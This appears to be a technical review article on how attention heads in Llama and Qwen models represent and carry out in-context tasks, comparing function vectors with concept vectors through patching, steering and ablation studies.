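For the 2026 paper, Opiełka and colleagues added two Qwen 2.5 models, with 7 and 72 billion parameters, and raised the number of relations to seven: antonyms, synonyms, categories, causes and effects (rain → wet), translations, past tenses and plurals. Each relation appeared in three formats: open-ended English, open-ended French and multiple-choice English. Each combination of relation and format had 50 prompts, for a total of 1,050. Open-ended prompts had five examples, and multiple-choice prompts, which are longer, had three. Some extra tests used Spanish.

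The researchers then ranked every head in each model twice, once by AIE and once by concept score. For the patching, they scrambled prompts by replacing the first word of each example, as in "house → cold, eagle → small, clean →". They averaged the effects over all three formats, whereas Todd and colleagues had used only open-ended English. This should favour heads that help in every format, where one would expect to find an abstract representation. For the larger Qwen model, they left out two sets of category prompts with anomalous effects, which did not change the top five heads.

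From each ranking they took the top K heads and summed their outputs. For prompt i,

$$\mathrm{FV}_i = \sum_{a \in A_{\mathrm{FV}}} a^{i} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{CV}_i = \sum_{a \in A_{\mathrm{CV}}} a^{i}$$

where $a^{i}$ is a head's output at the last position of the prompt, $A_{\mathrm{FV}}$ is the set of K heads with the highest AIE, and $A_{\mathrm{CV}}$ is the set of K heads with the highest concept score. The function vector and the concept vector therefore differ only in how the researchers chose the heads.

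### How the vectors group prompts

With five heads in each sum, Llama 3.1 70B's concept vectors grouped the prompts by relation, and its function vectors grouped them by format. The same contrast appeared in the other models and with different numbers of heads. Concept vectors had higher concept scores than function vectors, and lower RSA scores for separating open-ended from multiple-choice prompts.

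Both kinds of vector were affected by prompt format. Among prompts of the same format type, the mean cosine similarity was 0.55 for concept vectors and a surprisingly high 0.90 for function vectors. Most pairs of prompts within a format show different relations, so a mean of 0.90 implies that the function vectors for antonyms and plurals, for example, point in almost the same direction and differ only in a small part.

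The similarities between function vectors are strong evidence that format dominates them, but they don't exclude a small component that is the same across formats. Suppose that 90% of a function vector's squared length depends only on the format, and the other 10% identifies the relation in the same way in every format. Suppose also that the parts for different formats are orthogonal, as are the parts for different relations. Two vectors from the same format with different relations would then have a similarity of 0.9. Two antonym vectors from different formats would have a similarity of 0.1, which most people would call nearly orthogonal, even though the vectors share the part that identifies the relation.

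Opiełka and colleagues looked for an abstract component in function vectors. In Llama 3.1 70B, three heads ranked in the top ten for each of the three formats, and any abstract component should be in the heads that matter for every format. These heads' outputs grouped by relation within multiple-choice prompts, but their outputs for the same relation were again nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. The researchers infer that function vectors represent something like "antonym in multiple-choice format", while concept vectors represent "antonym". They allow that function vectors could have an abstract component that cosine similarity doesn't reveal.

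The function vectors might cluster by format simply because the model answers multiple-choice questions with a letter and open-ended ones with a word. To check this, the researchers wrote multiple-choice prompts without letters, so the model had to repeat the right option in full. The function vectors for these prompts still clustered by format.

The remaining difference is that a multiple-choice prompt already contains the answer. In the preprint, the function-vector heads were especially sensitive to whether the model had to find the answer in the prompt or come up with it. The researchers' question design may add to this effect. They drew the three wrong options at random from the answers to other questions about the same relation, so "unveil" came with "optional", "mild", "con" and "conceal". A model could choose "conceal" because it is the only option related to "unveil", without working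 out that the task is antonyms. The same strategy would work for synonyms, which could partly explain why multiple-choice function vectors are so alike. The concept vectors still grouped multiple-choice prompts by relation, so the model did register which relation the examples showed.

### How many heads appear on both lists

The researchers counted the heads that appear in the top K of both rankings:

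| Heads taken from each ranking (K) | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Qwen 7B | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 50 | 12 | 1 | 15 | 3 |
| 100 | 28 | 6 | 39 | 13 |

No model has a head in the top five of both lists. This is the main evidence against the strongest form of the single-circuit hypothesis. The lists overlap more at large K, especially in the two smaller models, and some of this overlap exceeds chance. But AIE is close to zero for most heads, so many heads that enter the list at K=100 probably have little effect on the answer.

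The concept ranking favors heads that distinguish all seven relations at once, a weakness that Opiełka and colleagues acknowledge. A head might write one vector for every antonym prompt, whatever its format, and a second vector, at right angles to the first, for every other prompt. It would detect antonyms perfectly across formats, but its concept score on these 1,050 prompts would be only about 0.23 because it treats the other six relations as alike. A head with a separate fixed vector for each relation would score 1. The researchers suggest that scoring heads for one relation at a time might find such specialists. Until someone does this, we can't rule out that some function-vector heads are abstract about a single relation.

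The two kinds of head are at roughly the same depths. When the researchers averaged each score over the heads in each layer, AIE and concept scores varied with depth in similar ways.

### Patching from one format into another

Patching within a single format could favour format-specific heads. If a head's output encodes "antonym in multiple-choice format", inserting it into a scrambled multiple-choice prompt supplies both the task and the format. Opiełka and colleagues therefore saved head outputs from clean prompts in one format and inserted them into scrambled prompts in another. An abstract head should do comparatively well on this test because its output is nearly the same in both formats.

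They ran all six combinations in Llama 3.1 70B. The table gives the largest AIE of any head, then how many of the top five heads were also among the five original function-vector heads or the five concept heads.

| Saved from | Inserted into | Largest AIE | Function-vector heads in top five | Concept heads in top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | French | 0.22 | 4 | 0 |
| French | English | 0.41 | 4 | 0 |
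| Multiple-choice | English | 0.23 | 3 | 0 |
| Multiple-choice | French | 0.12 | 4 | 0 |
| English | Multiple-choice | 0.02 | 2 | 0 |
| French | Multiple-choice | 0.01 | 1 | 0 |

Function-vector heads appeared in every row, and one of them, head 18 in layer 31, was always in the top five. No concept head appeared in any row.

The last two rows add little because no kind of head had much effect on multiple-choice prompts. The other four are much more informative. A head output saved from a multiple-choice prompt raised the probability of the right open-ended English answer by as much as 23 percentage points, which leaves open whether nearly orthogonal vectors can have the same effect.

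The absence of concept heads is good evidence that none of them can restore a task by itself. They may still contribute, because patching one head at a time misses heads that work only in combination.

### Steering a prompt that mixes two tasks

Concept vectors could describe the task accurately without influencing the model. To test this, Opiełka and colleagues built prompts that show two relations and tried to steer the model from one to the other. One example from the poster is "rich → poor, pretty → ugly, funny → boring, fast → rapide, strong → fort, start →". The first three pairs are antonyms and the last two are French translations. Without steering, models tend to continue with the translation. The steering is meant to produce the antonym, "end".

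For each relation and format, the researchers averaged the selected heads' outputs over 50 separate prompts, summed the averages, and added the result to the residual stream at the last position. They measured the change in the target word's probability over 100 mixed prompts per relation. Vectors from open-ended English prompts match the test format, since the mixed prompts are open-ended and the target word is English. Vectors from French or multiple-choice prompts show whether the effect persists when the format changes.

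The paper works through one query, "salty", in Llama 3.1 70B. Before steering, the most likely continuation was "sa", the start of the French word for "salty", at 49%, while the antonym "sweet" was at 2%. The researchers then added antonym vectors of both kinds from all three formats. The table shows the tokens that gained most, in percentage points.

| Antonym vector | From English examples | From French examples | From multiple-choice examples |
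|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector | "sweet" +56, "fresh" +16, "bland" +6 | "su" +31, "dou" +27, "frais" +5 | opening bracket +53, "A" +1 |
| Concept vector | "sweet" +49, "fresh" +8, "bland" +3 | "sweet" +54, "fresh" +9, "bland" +3 | "sweet" +35, "fresh" +12, "bland" +4 |

The English function vector had the biggest effect on "sweet". The French one produced the beginnings of French antonyms, "su" for *sucré* and "dou" for *doux*, which both mean sweet. The function vector from multiple-choice prompts made the model open a bracket, as it would before giving the letter of an answer. All three concept vectors, by contrast, made "sweet" much more likely.

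The broader results mostly follow this pattern. Function vectors generally gave larger gains when the formats matched. When the formats differed, they often lost much of their effect, especially if they came from multiple-choice prompts, but they kept it for some relations in some models. Concept vectors gave smaller gains, but their effect more often stayed positive.

Opiełka and colleagues describe this as a difference between equivariance and invariance. A function vector is equivariant, meaning that its effect changes with the format it came from, while a concept vector is closer to invariant. They propose writing the function vector as $a(f, \phi)$, which depends on both the task f and the format φ. If they are right, theories in which a model retrieves one fixed vector per task are incomplete.

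The preprint had a less favourable result for concept vectors. In an earlier version of this test, with ten randomly mixed examples, antonym vectors of any kind from multiple-choice prompts had almost no effect. The later paper used different heads, more relations and a different arrangement of examples, and it is hard to tell which of these changes explains the different result.

### Measuring consistency

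To compare the vectors' consistency, the researchers looked at the model's whole next-token distribution, not just the target word. Let q be the distribution after steering with the English vector, and p the distribution after steering with the French or multiple-choice vector of the same kind. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x) \ln \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

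The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. As an invented example, suppose the English vector gives "sweet" a probability of 0.6 and everything else 0.4. If the multiple-choice vector gives 0.5 and 0.5, the divergence is 0.02. If it gives 0.05 and 0.95, the divergence is 0.70.

Concept vectors had the lower divergence in all four models, and their advantage was greater for multiple-choice prompts than for French ones. But the measure is biased toward weak vectors, since a vector with no effect would leave both distributions unchanged and score a perfect zero. Concept vectors steer less strongly, so this bias may explain some of their advantage. It can't be the main reason in at least the "salty" example, because all three concept vectors had large effects in the same direction.

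### The Spanish tests

French function vectors also made French translations more likely across the seven relations, at least in the two larger models. Concept vectors from the same prompts left the probability of the French word almost unchanged. Function vectors from Spanish prompts raised the probability of French translations by nearly as much as the French ones did. So the vector seems to carry a general signal for a foreign language, and the French examples in the mixed prompt determine which one.

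The "salty" result leaves a doubt about concept vectors too. Every concept vector in the table led to an English word, which would happen whether the vector represented "antonym" in the abstract or "English antonym". Opiełka and colleagues distinguished these possibilities with prompts that mix Spanish antonyms and Spanish-to-English translations. After "vivo" (alive), the antonym in the right language is "muerto" (dead).

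Concept vectors taken from English examples made Llama 3.1 70B more likely to give the Spanish antonym, not an English one. Both kinds of vector had weaker effects than in the original test, but concept vectors were again more consistent. The Spanish result is the best evidence in the paper that concept vectors represent the relation without the language. It also suggests that the vector strengthens the antonym task, while the rest of the prompt determines the form of the answer.

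### The steering settings

For each model, Opiełka and colleagues tried six values between 1 and 50 for the number of heads, K, and five values between 1 and 15 for the steering multiplier, α. They picked the combination with the best average effect across formats, using only antonym prompts. The chosen combinations had one to five heads and a multiplier of 10 or 15.

The antonym results, including "salty", therefore come from the relation the researchers used to tune the settings, so the other six relations are a cleaner test. The paper also lists only one combination of settings per model, apparently for both kinds of vector. In the preprint, concept vectors worked best at ten times their natural size and function vectors at their natural size, though those function vectors contained 20 or 100 heads. A shared setting could put one kind at a disadvantage, so the exact size of the gap between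 them deserves less weight than the qualitative difference in what they make the model write.

### Starting a task and modulating one

Concept vectors work poorly when the prompt contains no examples. In the preprint, adding an antonym function vector to a query without examples gave about 50% accuracy in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 14% for the concept vector. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the figures were 58% and 2%. The 2026 paper also found that concept vectors had little effect on such prompts.

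Opiełka and colleagues suggest that function vectors are needed to start a task, while concept vectors can only modulate one that the prompt has already introduced. A mixed prompt contains three antonym examples, so the concept vector can strengthen the antonym task. A bare "clean" introduces no task to strengthen. Scrambled examples don't either, which would explain why activation patching doesn't find concept heads.

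If this reading is correct, the evidence against a causal role for concept heads is more limited than it appears. AIE measures whether a head can restore a task that the scrambling has destroyed, and steering a bare query measures whether a vector can start a task without examples. Concept vectors supposedly can't do either, but the model could still rely on concept heads when it reads an ordinary prompt with good examples, which neither method tests.

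The difference could also come from how strong a push each prompt needs. A mixed prompt already makes the antonym a plausible answer, so a moderate push may be enough to produce it, while a bare query needs a much stronger one. The gap between 2% and 58% makes this explanation less plausible for the larger model, but the experiments don't rule it out.

### Two explanations

Opiełka and colleagues did not study how the two sets of heads interact while a model runs, or how they develop in training. They offer two hypotheses about how the sets are related and regard both as open.

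One view is that concept heads detect the task and function-vector heads execute it. Its proponents cite Lindsey and colleagues, who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Features for the idea of a capital promoted features for saying a capital, which promoted "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the features for the idea of a capital, the features for saying a capital also weakened, but the features for Texas were largely unaffected.

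A similar division appears in *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* by Han, Song and colleagues (2024). They trained a small transformer on four kinds of regression problem that differed in which inputs mattered. As the model learned to represent the four kinds separately, it also learned a procedure suited to each. Replacing a middle layer's activations with the average for a different kind of problem made the model's errors much larger.

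But in both of these cases, changing the detector changed the output. If concept heads pass what they detect to function-vector heads, patching a concept head should also raise the right answer's probability, yet in Llama 3.1 70B no concept head was among the five with the largest effect. The detection hypothesis needs an explanation for this, perhaps that several concept heads must change together.

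The other hypothesis is that the two sets of heads work independently and the concept heads are a backup circuit. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found backup heads in GPT-2 small that take over when researchers disable the heads that copy "Mary" to the output after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they ablated a whole attention layer, another layer made up for part of the loss.

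Opiełka and colleagues give two reasons to take this hypothesis seriously. Concept heads and function-vector heads sit in similar layers, which suggests that they work in parallel, and patching showed no causal effect for concept heads. The first reason is weak because a concept head could sit one layer before the function-vector head that reads its output. Averages over layers would hardly show that difference.

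They also cite evidence that models can carry out the same task in more than one way. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, extracted function vectors from written instructions ("Map a country to its capital city") as well as from examples. The two kinds of prompt shared only seven of their top 20 heads in the Llama models with 3 billion parameters, and only four in those with 8 billion. Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either alone, although in some models adding one vector twice worked about as well. These results make several parallel mechanisms more plausible, but they don't show that concept heads form one of them, because the study chose all its heads for their causal effect.

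A backup should also be able to do the job of what it replaces. The backup heads in GPT-2 can supply the name themselves when the usual heads are removed. Concept vectors could barely get the larger Llama model to produce an antonym from a query without examples, so if concept heads are a backup, they must depend on examples in the prompt or on help from other heads.

Ablation could distinguish the two hypotheses. If concept heads detect the task for function-vector heads, removing them should change the function-vector heads' output and make the model less accurate. If they are a backup, removing them should do little harm as long as the function-vector heads are working. The 2026 paper does not include this experiment. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues, 2026) later reported that ablating concept heads lowers accuracy on a pattern-completion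 task, though by less than ablating function-vector heads.

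## The view that the two jobs are stages of one pathway

The heads that represent a task can be different from the heads that perform it and still belong to the same mechanism, because early heads may write what they extract into the residual stream for later heads to use. A researcher who ranked heads once by how well they represent the task and again by their effect on the answer would then get two different lists from a single pathway.

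The detection-and-execution proposal is one version of this view, and the three-stage circuit for ABA rules has the same general structure. The view is also consistent with the weakest form of the single-circuit hypothesis, as long as the early heads' output is abstract. It conflicts with the separate-mechanisms view because it predicts that disabling the early heads would impair the later ones.

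### Following one prompt through a model

The most detailed account of such a pathway concerns a simpler task than antonyms. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied prompts that label short sentences with arbitrary words. In one prompt, "The soup was cold and the waiter rude" is labelled "bar", and "A gorgeous evening with old friends" is labelled "foo". Up to twelve such examples precede an unlabelled complaint, "I would not go back to that place", and an arrow. The right continuation is "bar", which the model can learn only from the prompt.

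The account depends on how an attention head selects what to copy. The head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at every position it can attend to. It attends most to the positions whose keys best match the query, and what it copies from them is a third vector, the value. In Qwen3-4B, the main model in the study, the prompt goes through four steps:

1. About twenty writer heads, in layers 10 to 23 of 36, attend from each label back to its sentence and write the sentence's class into the residual stream at the label. The position of "bar" then holds both the label and the information that it followed a complaint.
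2. At the final arrow, two heads in layers 22 and 23 write the class of the unlabelled sentence.
3. About ninety reader heads in the upper layers match this class against the classes stored at the labels, attend most to the labels that match, and copy them to the arrow. The stored class serves as the key and the label as the value.
4. Later layers turn what the readers have copied into a higher probability for "bar".

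A class's vector at the labels is almost at right angles to its vector at the arrow, with a cosine similarity of 0.07. The two still match because each reader transforms both vectors before comparing them. Two components can therefore be part of the same computation even if their outputs have a low cosine similarity.

Gao and Gao describe a reader's attention with a formula. Suppose the prompt has $N$ labels, and $k$ of them belong to the same class as the unlabelled sentence. Let $L$ be the head's matching score for those labels, with the score for the other labels set to zero. The matching labels then have a combined weight of $M = k e^{L}$, and they receive this share of the head's attention:

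$$\text{share} = \frac{M}{M + (N - k) + r + e^{s}}$$

Here $s$ is the score of the first token in the prompt, which absorbs attention that the head doesn't use elsewhere, and $r$ covers all remaining tokens. In an invented example with six matching labels out of twelve and $L = 1.5$, the matching labels contribute about 27 to the denominator and the other labels 6. The matching labels then get 60% of the attention if the last two terms add up to 12, but 29% if they add up to 60.

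The model appears to use the first token's score as a switch. Sixteen heads in early layers detect whether any label has occurred twice, and their signal lowers $s$ at the arrow, which lets the readers attend to the labels. When no label repeats, one of the strongest readers puts 91% of its attention on the first token and copies almost nothing useful. The formula fitted most readers well on prompts with twelve examples but failed on prompts with eighteen, where it predicted too much attention to the matching labels.

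### Swapping labels and swapping sentences

To test whether the label and the class take the routes described above, Gao and Gao changed one at a time. They measured the margin, the log-probability of the right label minus that of the other label, in nats (natural-log units). At a margin of 2 nats, the right label is about seven times as likely as the other.

In the label swap, they exchanged "foo" and "bar" throughout a prompt and left the sentences unchanged. In the sentence swap, they kept the labels but replaced one example's sentence with one from the other class. They then ran the original prompt and patched in selected activations from the changed one. The table shows how much Qwen's margin changed, including when they patched only the keys or only the values that eight of the sharpest readers use.

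| What changed | Label swap | Sentence swap |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt itself | −7.18 | −2.87 |
| Readers' keys only | +0.56 | −0.55 |
| Readers' values only | −2.16 | +0.10 |

The label affected the answer through the values and the class affected it through the keys, as the account requires. Eight heads carried only part of either effect. Across all the heads in layers 21 to 29, the values at the labels carried 86% of the label swap's effect. Replacing a sentence with another of the same class moved the margin by only 0.08 nats, so the sentence swap measures the effect of class, not wording. In Llama 3.2 3B, the sentence swap had a much smaller effect, 0.23 nats, most of which passed through the middle layers.

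A third experiment measured how much of a class change passes through the readers. Gao and Gao replaced the outputs of twenty readers at the final arrow with their outputs on a prompt in which a sentence's class had changed. This reproduced about 60% of the change in the margin in Qwen, about half in Llama, and all of it in SmolLM3-3B. The readers are therefore a major route from the stored class to the answer, though not the only one in every model.

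Gao and Gao also supplied the first stage's output themselves. Qwen can't learn from examples to label words by whether they have an odd or even number of letters, and they found no linear representation of that property at the arrow. When they added a class vector at the appropriate labels and at the arrow, accuracy rose from 50% (chance) to 71%. The later heads could evidently use a class that the model had failed to compute. They had to know each word's class to do this, so the experiment shows that the second stage can work when the first has failed, but not how the first works.

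### Many heads with small effects

No writer head carried more than 5% of the effect of storing the class, although the top twenty together carried between 64% and 92%. Similarly, ablating twenty reader heads lowered Qwen's margin by 0.74 nats, but the most important reader accounted for only 0.09 nats. Ablating twenty random heads from the same layers raised the margin by 0.02 nats.

Gao and Gao attribute this to how little each head can write. No head contributed more than 0.2 nats directly to the answer, so a margin of 1.3 nats needs at least seven heads. But this can't be the whole explanation, because amplifying three readers did not make up for the loss of the other seventeen. Those seventeen must carry some information that the three lack.

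About two dozen other heads work against whichever label came last. Ablating them nearly tripled the margin but left the model biased towards that label. A ranking by AIE would put such heads at the bottom, even though they keep the order of the examples from deciding the answer.

If a stage consists of many weak heads, patching one at a time will give most of them scores near zero, and a list of the top five or ten, like those Opiełka and colleagues compared, may leave out the whole stage. Opiełka and colleagues also recorded and patched heads at the last position in the prompt, whereas the writers act at the labels. A model could therefore have a representing stage that does not show up in either of their rankings.

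Gao and Gao's account covers two-class labelling with short sentences and at most twelve examples. They found the same kinds of heads in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and the heads they identified in the base model still did the retrieval in an instruction-tuned version. All of these models are small by current standards. The right answer always appears in the prompt, so the account can't explain how a model produces an antonym that isn't there, such as "dirty". Every prompt also has the same layout, so the results don't show whether the stored class would look the same in a multiple-choice question.

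### How a model assembles a function vector

For tasks that need more than copying, the function vector is the obvious candidate for what one stage passes to the next. In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) traced the information that goes into this vector in Gemma-2 2B on five tasks, including naming a country's capital and putting a verb in the past tense. To cut the connection between two positions, they replaced the keys and values that one receives from the other with ones computed from random words.

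They first kept only the connections that let each example form its own representation and let the final position collect the results. The model retained at least 85% of its normal accuracy on three tasks but less than 60% on the capitals and word-capitalisation tasks. Restoring some connections between examples brought accuracy with ten examples to at least 90% of normal on every task. The researchers concluded that the model works in two steps. In the lower layers, later examples take in information from earlier ones, a step the researchers call contextualization. In the middle and upper layers, the final position aggregates information from the examples, and the function-vector heads do much of the aggregation.

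The aggregating connections pass on the relation rather than the particular words. When Bakalova and colleagues replaced what the final position received with activations from other correct country–capital pairs, the model stayed accurate. With mismatched pairs such as "Canada → Beijing", accuracy collapsed. Three other tasks gave the same results, but the model could still match athletes to sports when the pairs were mismatched, apparently because it only needed the information that the inputs were people and the outputs were sports.

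Contextualization matters most when examples are ambiguous. "Put → put" fits both the past-tense task and simple copying. With seven such verbs among ten examples, the intact model was 95% accurate, but with each example processed in isolation it reached only 56%, and most of its errors were copies. Bakalova and colleagues found that accuracy depended on information passing from the ambiguous examples to the clear ones, rather than the other way around, perhaps so that the signal from the clear examples could override the misleading one.

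Unlike Gao and Gao's readers, the aggregating heads that Bakalova and colleagues found attend to an example about equally whether or not it resembles the final input. The difference makes sense because every country–capital pair is equally good evidence of what to do with a new country, while only the labels of complaints help to label a new complaint. In-context learning may therefore involve several pathways that share a general plan but differ in what the later heads select.

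Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, asked whether the function vector for a whole prompt is simply the sum of contributions from its examples. To isolate the contribution $v_i$ of example $i$, they let the final position attend only to that example and the final input. They then looked for weights $w_i$ such that

$$v_{\text{FV}} \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_i$$

A head's output is always a weighted sum of values, but its weights normally depend on the prompt. The researchers made the test harder by using one set of weights for a whole batch of prompts. The fit was still close. In Gemma-2 2B, the mean cosine similarity between the real and the reconstructed vectors was at least 0.925, and the mean $R^2$, the share of variation the sum explains, was at least 0.875.

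Some of this fit comes from what all prompts for a task share. When Wang and colleagues tried to reconstruct each function vector from the examples of a different prompt, the cosine similarity was often already 0.80 to 0.85. Their causal test is therefore more convincing. They added the reconstructed vectors to prompts without examples and recovered most of the accuracy of the real ones. In a smaller check with twenty examples, on two tasks and two Gemma models, the reconstructed vectors gave between 0.82 and 1.12 times the accuracy of the real ones, although the geometric fit was mostly weaker.

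In one set of past-tense prompts, contextualization shifted weight toward the unambiguous examples, which were the second and fourth of five. When the model processed the examples in isolation, the weights were 0.10, 0.21, 0.16, 0.32 and 0.35, so the last example counted most even though it was ambiguous. With the connections between examples intact, the weights were 0.21, 0.39, 0.07, 0.50 and −0.01, so the two unambiguous examples counted most.

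Contextualization could improve the function vector by changing which examples the heads attend to, through the queries and keys, or by changing what they copy, through the values. Wang and colleagues computed function vectors with each part taken either from the intact model (1) or from the model with isolated examples (0). If $F(\text{QK}, \text{V})$ is the accuracy that the resulting vector produces, the contribution of the queries and keys is their average gain over the two possible orders of switching:

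$$\phi_{\text{QK}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[F(1,0) - F(0,0)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[F(1,1) - F(0,1)\big]$$

For example, suppose accuracy is 0.30 with neither part contextualized, 0.50 with only the queries and keys, 0.36 with only the values, and 0.60 with both. The queries and keys contribute 0.22 of the 0.30 gain, and the values 0.08. In the real data for ambiguous tasks, the queries and keys contributed at least 0.05 in 146 of 180 settings, while the values did so in 56. So the early stage improves the function vector mainly by directing the later heads to the informative examples.

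### Task recognition and task learning

Another line of work divides in-context learning by function. Task recognition means identifying the set of possible answers, such as "positive" and "negative", and task learning means working out which answer goes with which input. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for heads that specialise in each. Let $u_y$ be the vector that the output layer uses to score label $y$, $y^*$ the right label, and $P a$ the part of a head's output $a$ that lies in the space spanned by the label vectors. The two scores are

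$$\text{TR}(a) = \lVert P a \rVert \qquad\qquad \text{TL}(a) = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{y' \neq y^*}\, a \cdot (u_{y^*} - u_{y'})}{\lVert P a \rVert}$$

Suppose the right label's vector is (1, 0, 0) and the wrong label's is (0, 1, 0). A head that outputs (3, 3, 0) has a recognition score of 4.2 and a learning score of 0, because it promotes both labels equally. A head that outputs (1, 0, 4) has a recognition score of only 1, but its learning score is also 1, because it promotes only the right label.

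The researchers ablated the top 3% of heads of each kind in Llama 3 8B and averaged the results over seven classification datasets. Without the recognition heads, the share of answers that were valid labels fell from nearly 100% to about 20%, and accuracy also fell sharply. Without the learning heads, accuracy fell by about 30%, but most answers were still valid labels.

Recognition heads generally lie deeper than learning heads. This doesn't support the pipeline their names suggest, in which the model first recognises the task and then applies the mapping. Both scores also measure what a head contributes to particular output words. The study therefore shows that the two groups of heads do different jobs in producing the answer, and neither group corresponds to the concept heads that Opiełka and colleagues found.

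### What a double dissociation requires

*Task Schema and Binding* (Kim, 2025) proposes a similar division between the type of task, called the schema, and the specific pairings in the examples, called bindings. In "Tim → basketball", the schema is that names go with sports, and the binding is that Tim goes with basketball. Kim describes the evidence as a double dissociation, a term from neuropsychology.

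One patient might understand speech but barely be able to speak. This single dissociation doesn't show that speaking and understanding rely on separate systems, because speaking may be harder and so suffer first from any damage. A second patient who speaks fluently but understands little rules out that explanation. A double dissociation therefore needs two interventions and two measurements, with both measurements taken after each intervention.

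Kim ran two patching experiments. The first copied the outputs of late MLPs, the blocks that process each position separately, from a prompt pairing names with foods into one pairing names with sports. The second copied the whole residual stream after layer 22 of a 24-layer model from a prompt with "Tim → basketball" into one with "Tim → tennis".

| Intervention | Did the task type change? | Did the pairing change? |
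|---|---|---|
| Patch late MLP outputs | Shift towards foods in 100% of trials | Not reported |
| Patch the residual stream | Not reported | "Basketball" in 62% of trials |

The experiments don't show a double dissociation because half of the necessary results are missing. The 100% and 62% figures can't replace those results because they use different criteria for success. Any increase in the total probability of food words counts toward the first figure, while the second requires one exact word to become the top prediction. The interventions also overlap, since the residual stream after layer 22 already contains the outputs of the earlier late MLPs. The second patch therefore probably transfers the schema as well.

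Another of Kim's results is closer to a cross-check. Patching in late MLP outputs from a prompt of the same category preserved almost all of the benefit of the examples in eight models, while patching in outputs from a different category preserved almost none of it. This supports the claim that late MLPs carry the category. But these layers are near the output, so a patch there could favour foods just by making food words more likely, without representing the task any more abstractly.

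Yang, Cho and Inoue come closer to a double dissociation. They scrambled the letters in the example texts, which left the labels intact but removed any mapping to learn. Ablating the learning heads then made little difference, while ablating the recognition heads still severely harmed performance. When they instead replaced the labels with arbitrary tokens, ablating the recognition heads had little effect, and ablating the learning heads did about as much harm as usual. The two groups therefore depend on different information in the prompt. But their effects on accuracy aren't fully independent, because an answer that isn't a valid label can't be right.

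Even a complete double dissociation does not necessarily reveal two separate mechanisms. Gao and Gao found such a dissociation. The label swap worked through the readers' values and not their keys, and the sentence swap worked through the keys and not the values. But these keys and values belong to the same heads, which need both to copy the right label, so the two parts depend on each other even though they handle different information.

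### Disabling the first stage

The three views make different predictions about what happens when a researcher disables each group of heads.

| View | Disable the representing heads | Disable the acting heads |
|---|---|---|
| One circuit | Both jobs suffer, because the heads are the same | Both jobs suffer |
| Separate mechanisms | The representation suffers, but performance mostly survives | Performance suffers, but the representation survives |
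| Stages of one pathway | The representation suffers, then the acting heads' output, then performance | Performance suffers, but the representation survives |

Disabling the representing heads and examining what the acting heads then write could distinguish the last two views. Both views imply the same result when the acting heads are disabled, so showing that a model still represents antonyms after losing its function-vector heads would not help decide between them.

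Wang and colleagues did something close to this when they cut the connections between examples. The function-vector heads then usually produced a less effective vector on ambiguous tasks. Han and colleagues describe in-context learning as encoding the task and then decoding it into a procedure, and they found similar evidence when they replaced the encoding in their small regression model. Both results show that later processing depends on earlier processing. But neither intervention isolated heads that represent the task abstractly, because Wang and colleagues cut connections between positions and Han and colleagues replaced the activations of a whole layer.

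Removing individual heads gives less clear results. Ablating six of Qwen's writers did no more harm than ablating six random heads from the same layers. But when Gao and Gao built a three-layer transformer by hand to follow their account, ablating its writers reduced the margin to zero. The difference could arise because Qwen spreads the writing over many heads, or because the named writers matter less than the patching suggests. Researchers who ablate a few concept heads and see little change will face the same ambiguity.

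A loss of accuracy would be ambiguous too, because ablation can cause general damage. A rescue experiment can help rule this out. The researcher leaves the first stage disabled and restores only the signal it would have sent. If performance recovers, the loss of accuracy came from the missing signal.

Gao and Gao did this for the switch that responds to repeated labels. Ablating the sixteen heads that detect repeats weakened the signal at the arrow and lowered Qwen's margin by 0.28 nats. Adding the signal back brought the margin to within 0.04 nats of normal. In the other two models, ablating the corresponding heads also moved the signal in the predicted direction, but the margin did not change with it as it did in Qwen. Gao and Gao attribute this to other information that those heads carry. The signal is also much simpler than a relation such as "antonym", since it indicates only that some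 label has occurred twice.

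## Are they really different heads?

In each of the four models that Opiełka and colleagues studied, no head is in the top five of both rankings, and they describe the two sets of heads as largely distinct. To judge that description, we need to know how much overlap to expect between two unrelated rankings, and between two measurements of the same property.

### Overlap by chance

Suppose a model has N heads and each ranking picks K of them at random. Each of the K concept heads then has a K/N chance of also being on the function-vector list, so the expected number of shared heads is

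$$K \times \frac{K}{N} = \frac{K^2}{N}$$

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so N is 1,024. Two random lists of ten heads would share 0.1 heads on average, and would share none about nine times out of ten. In the two largest models, which have 5,120 heads each, the average would be 0.02. The lack of overlap at the top is therefore what we would expect from unrelated lists. It is strong evidence that the two rankings differ, but it doesn't show that abstract heads are less likely than other heads to be causal.

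The longer lists, however, overlap more than expected by chance. With K = 100, they share 28 heads in Llama 8B, compared with about 10 expected by chance, and 13 in Qwen 2.5 72B, compared with about 2.

Opiełka and colleagues tested their overlaps against this kind of chance, treating every head as equally likely to be on either list. The weakest of the four results at K = 100 is in Llama 70B, where the lists share six heads. An overlap that large would occur by chance about 1% of the time. The overlap of 13 in Qwen 72B would occur less than once in a million times, so the two rankings are related in some way.

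### Shared depth

The connection could be as simple as depth. If both kinds of head are mostly in the middle layers, the lists draw on a smaller pool and will share more heads by accident. In a layer with H heads, of which f are on the function-vector list and c are on the concept list, chance gives fc/H shared heads. Summing over layers gives the expected overlap for any spread:

$$E = \sum_\ell \frac{f_\ell\, c_\ell}{H}$$

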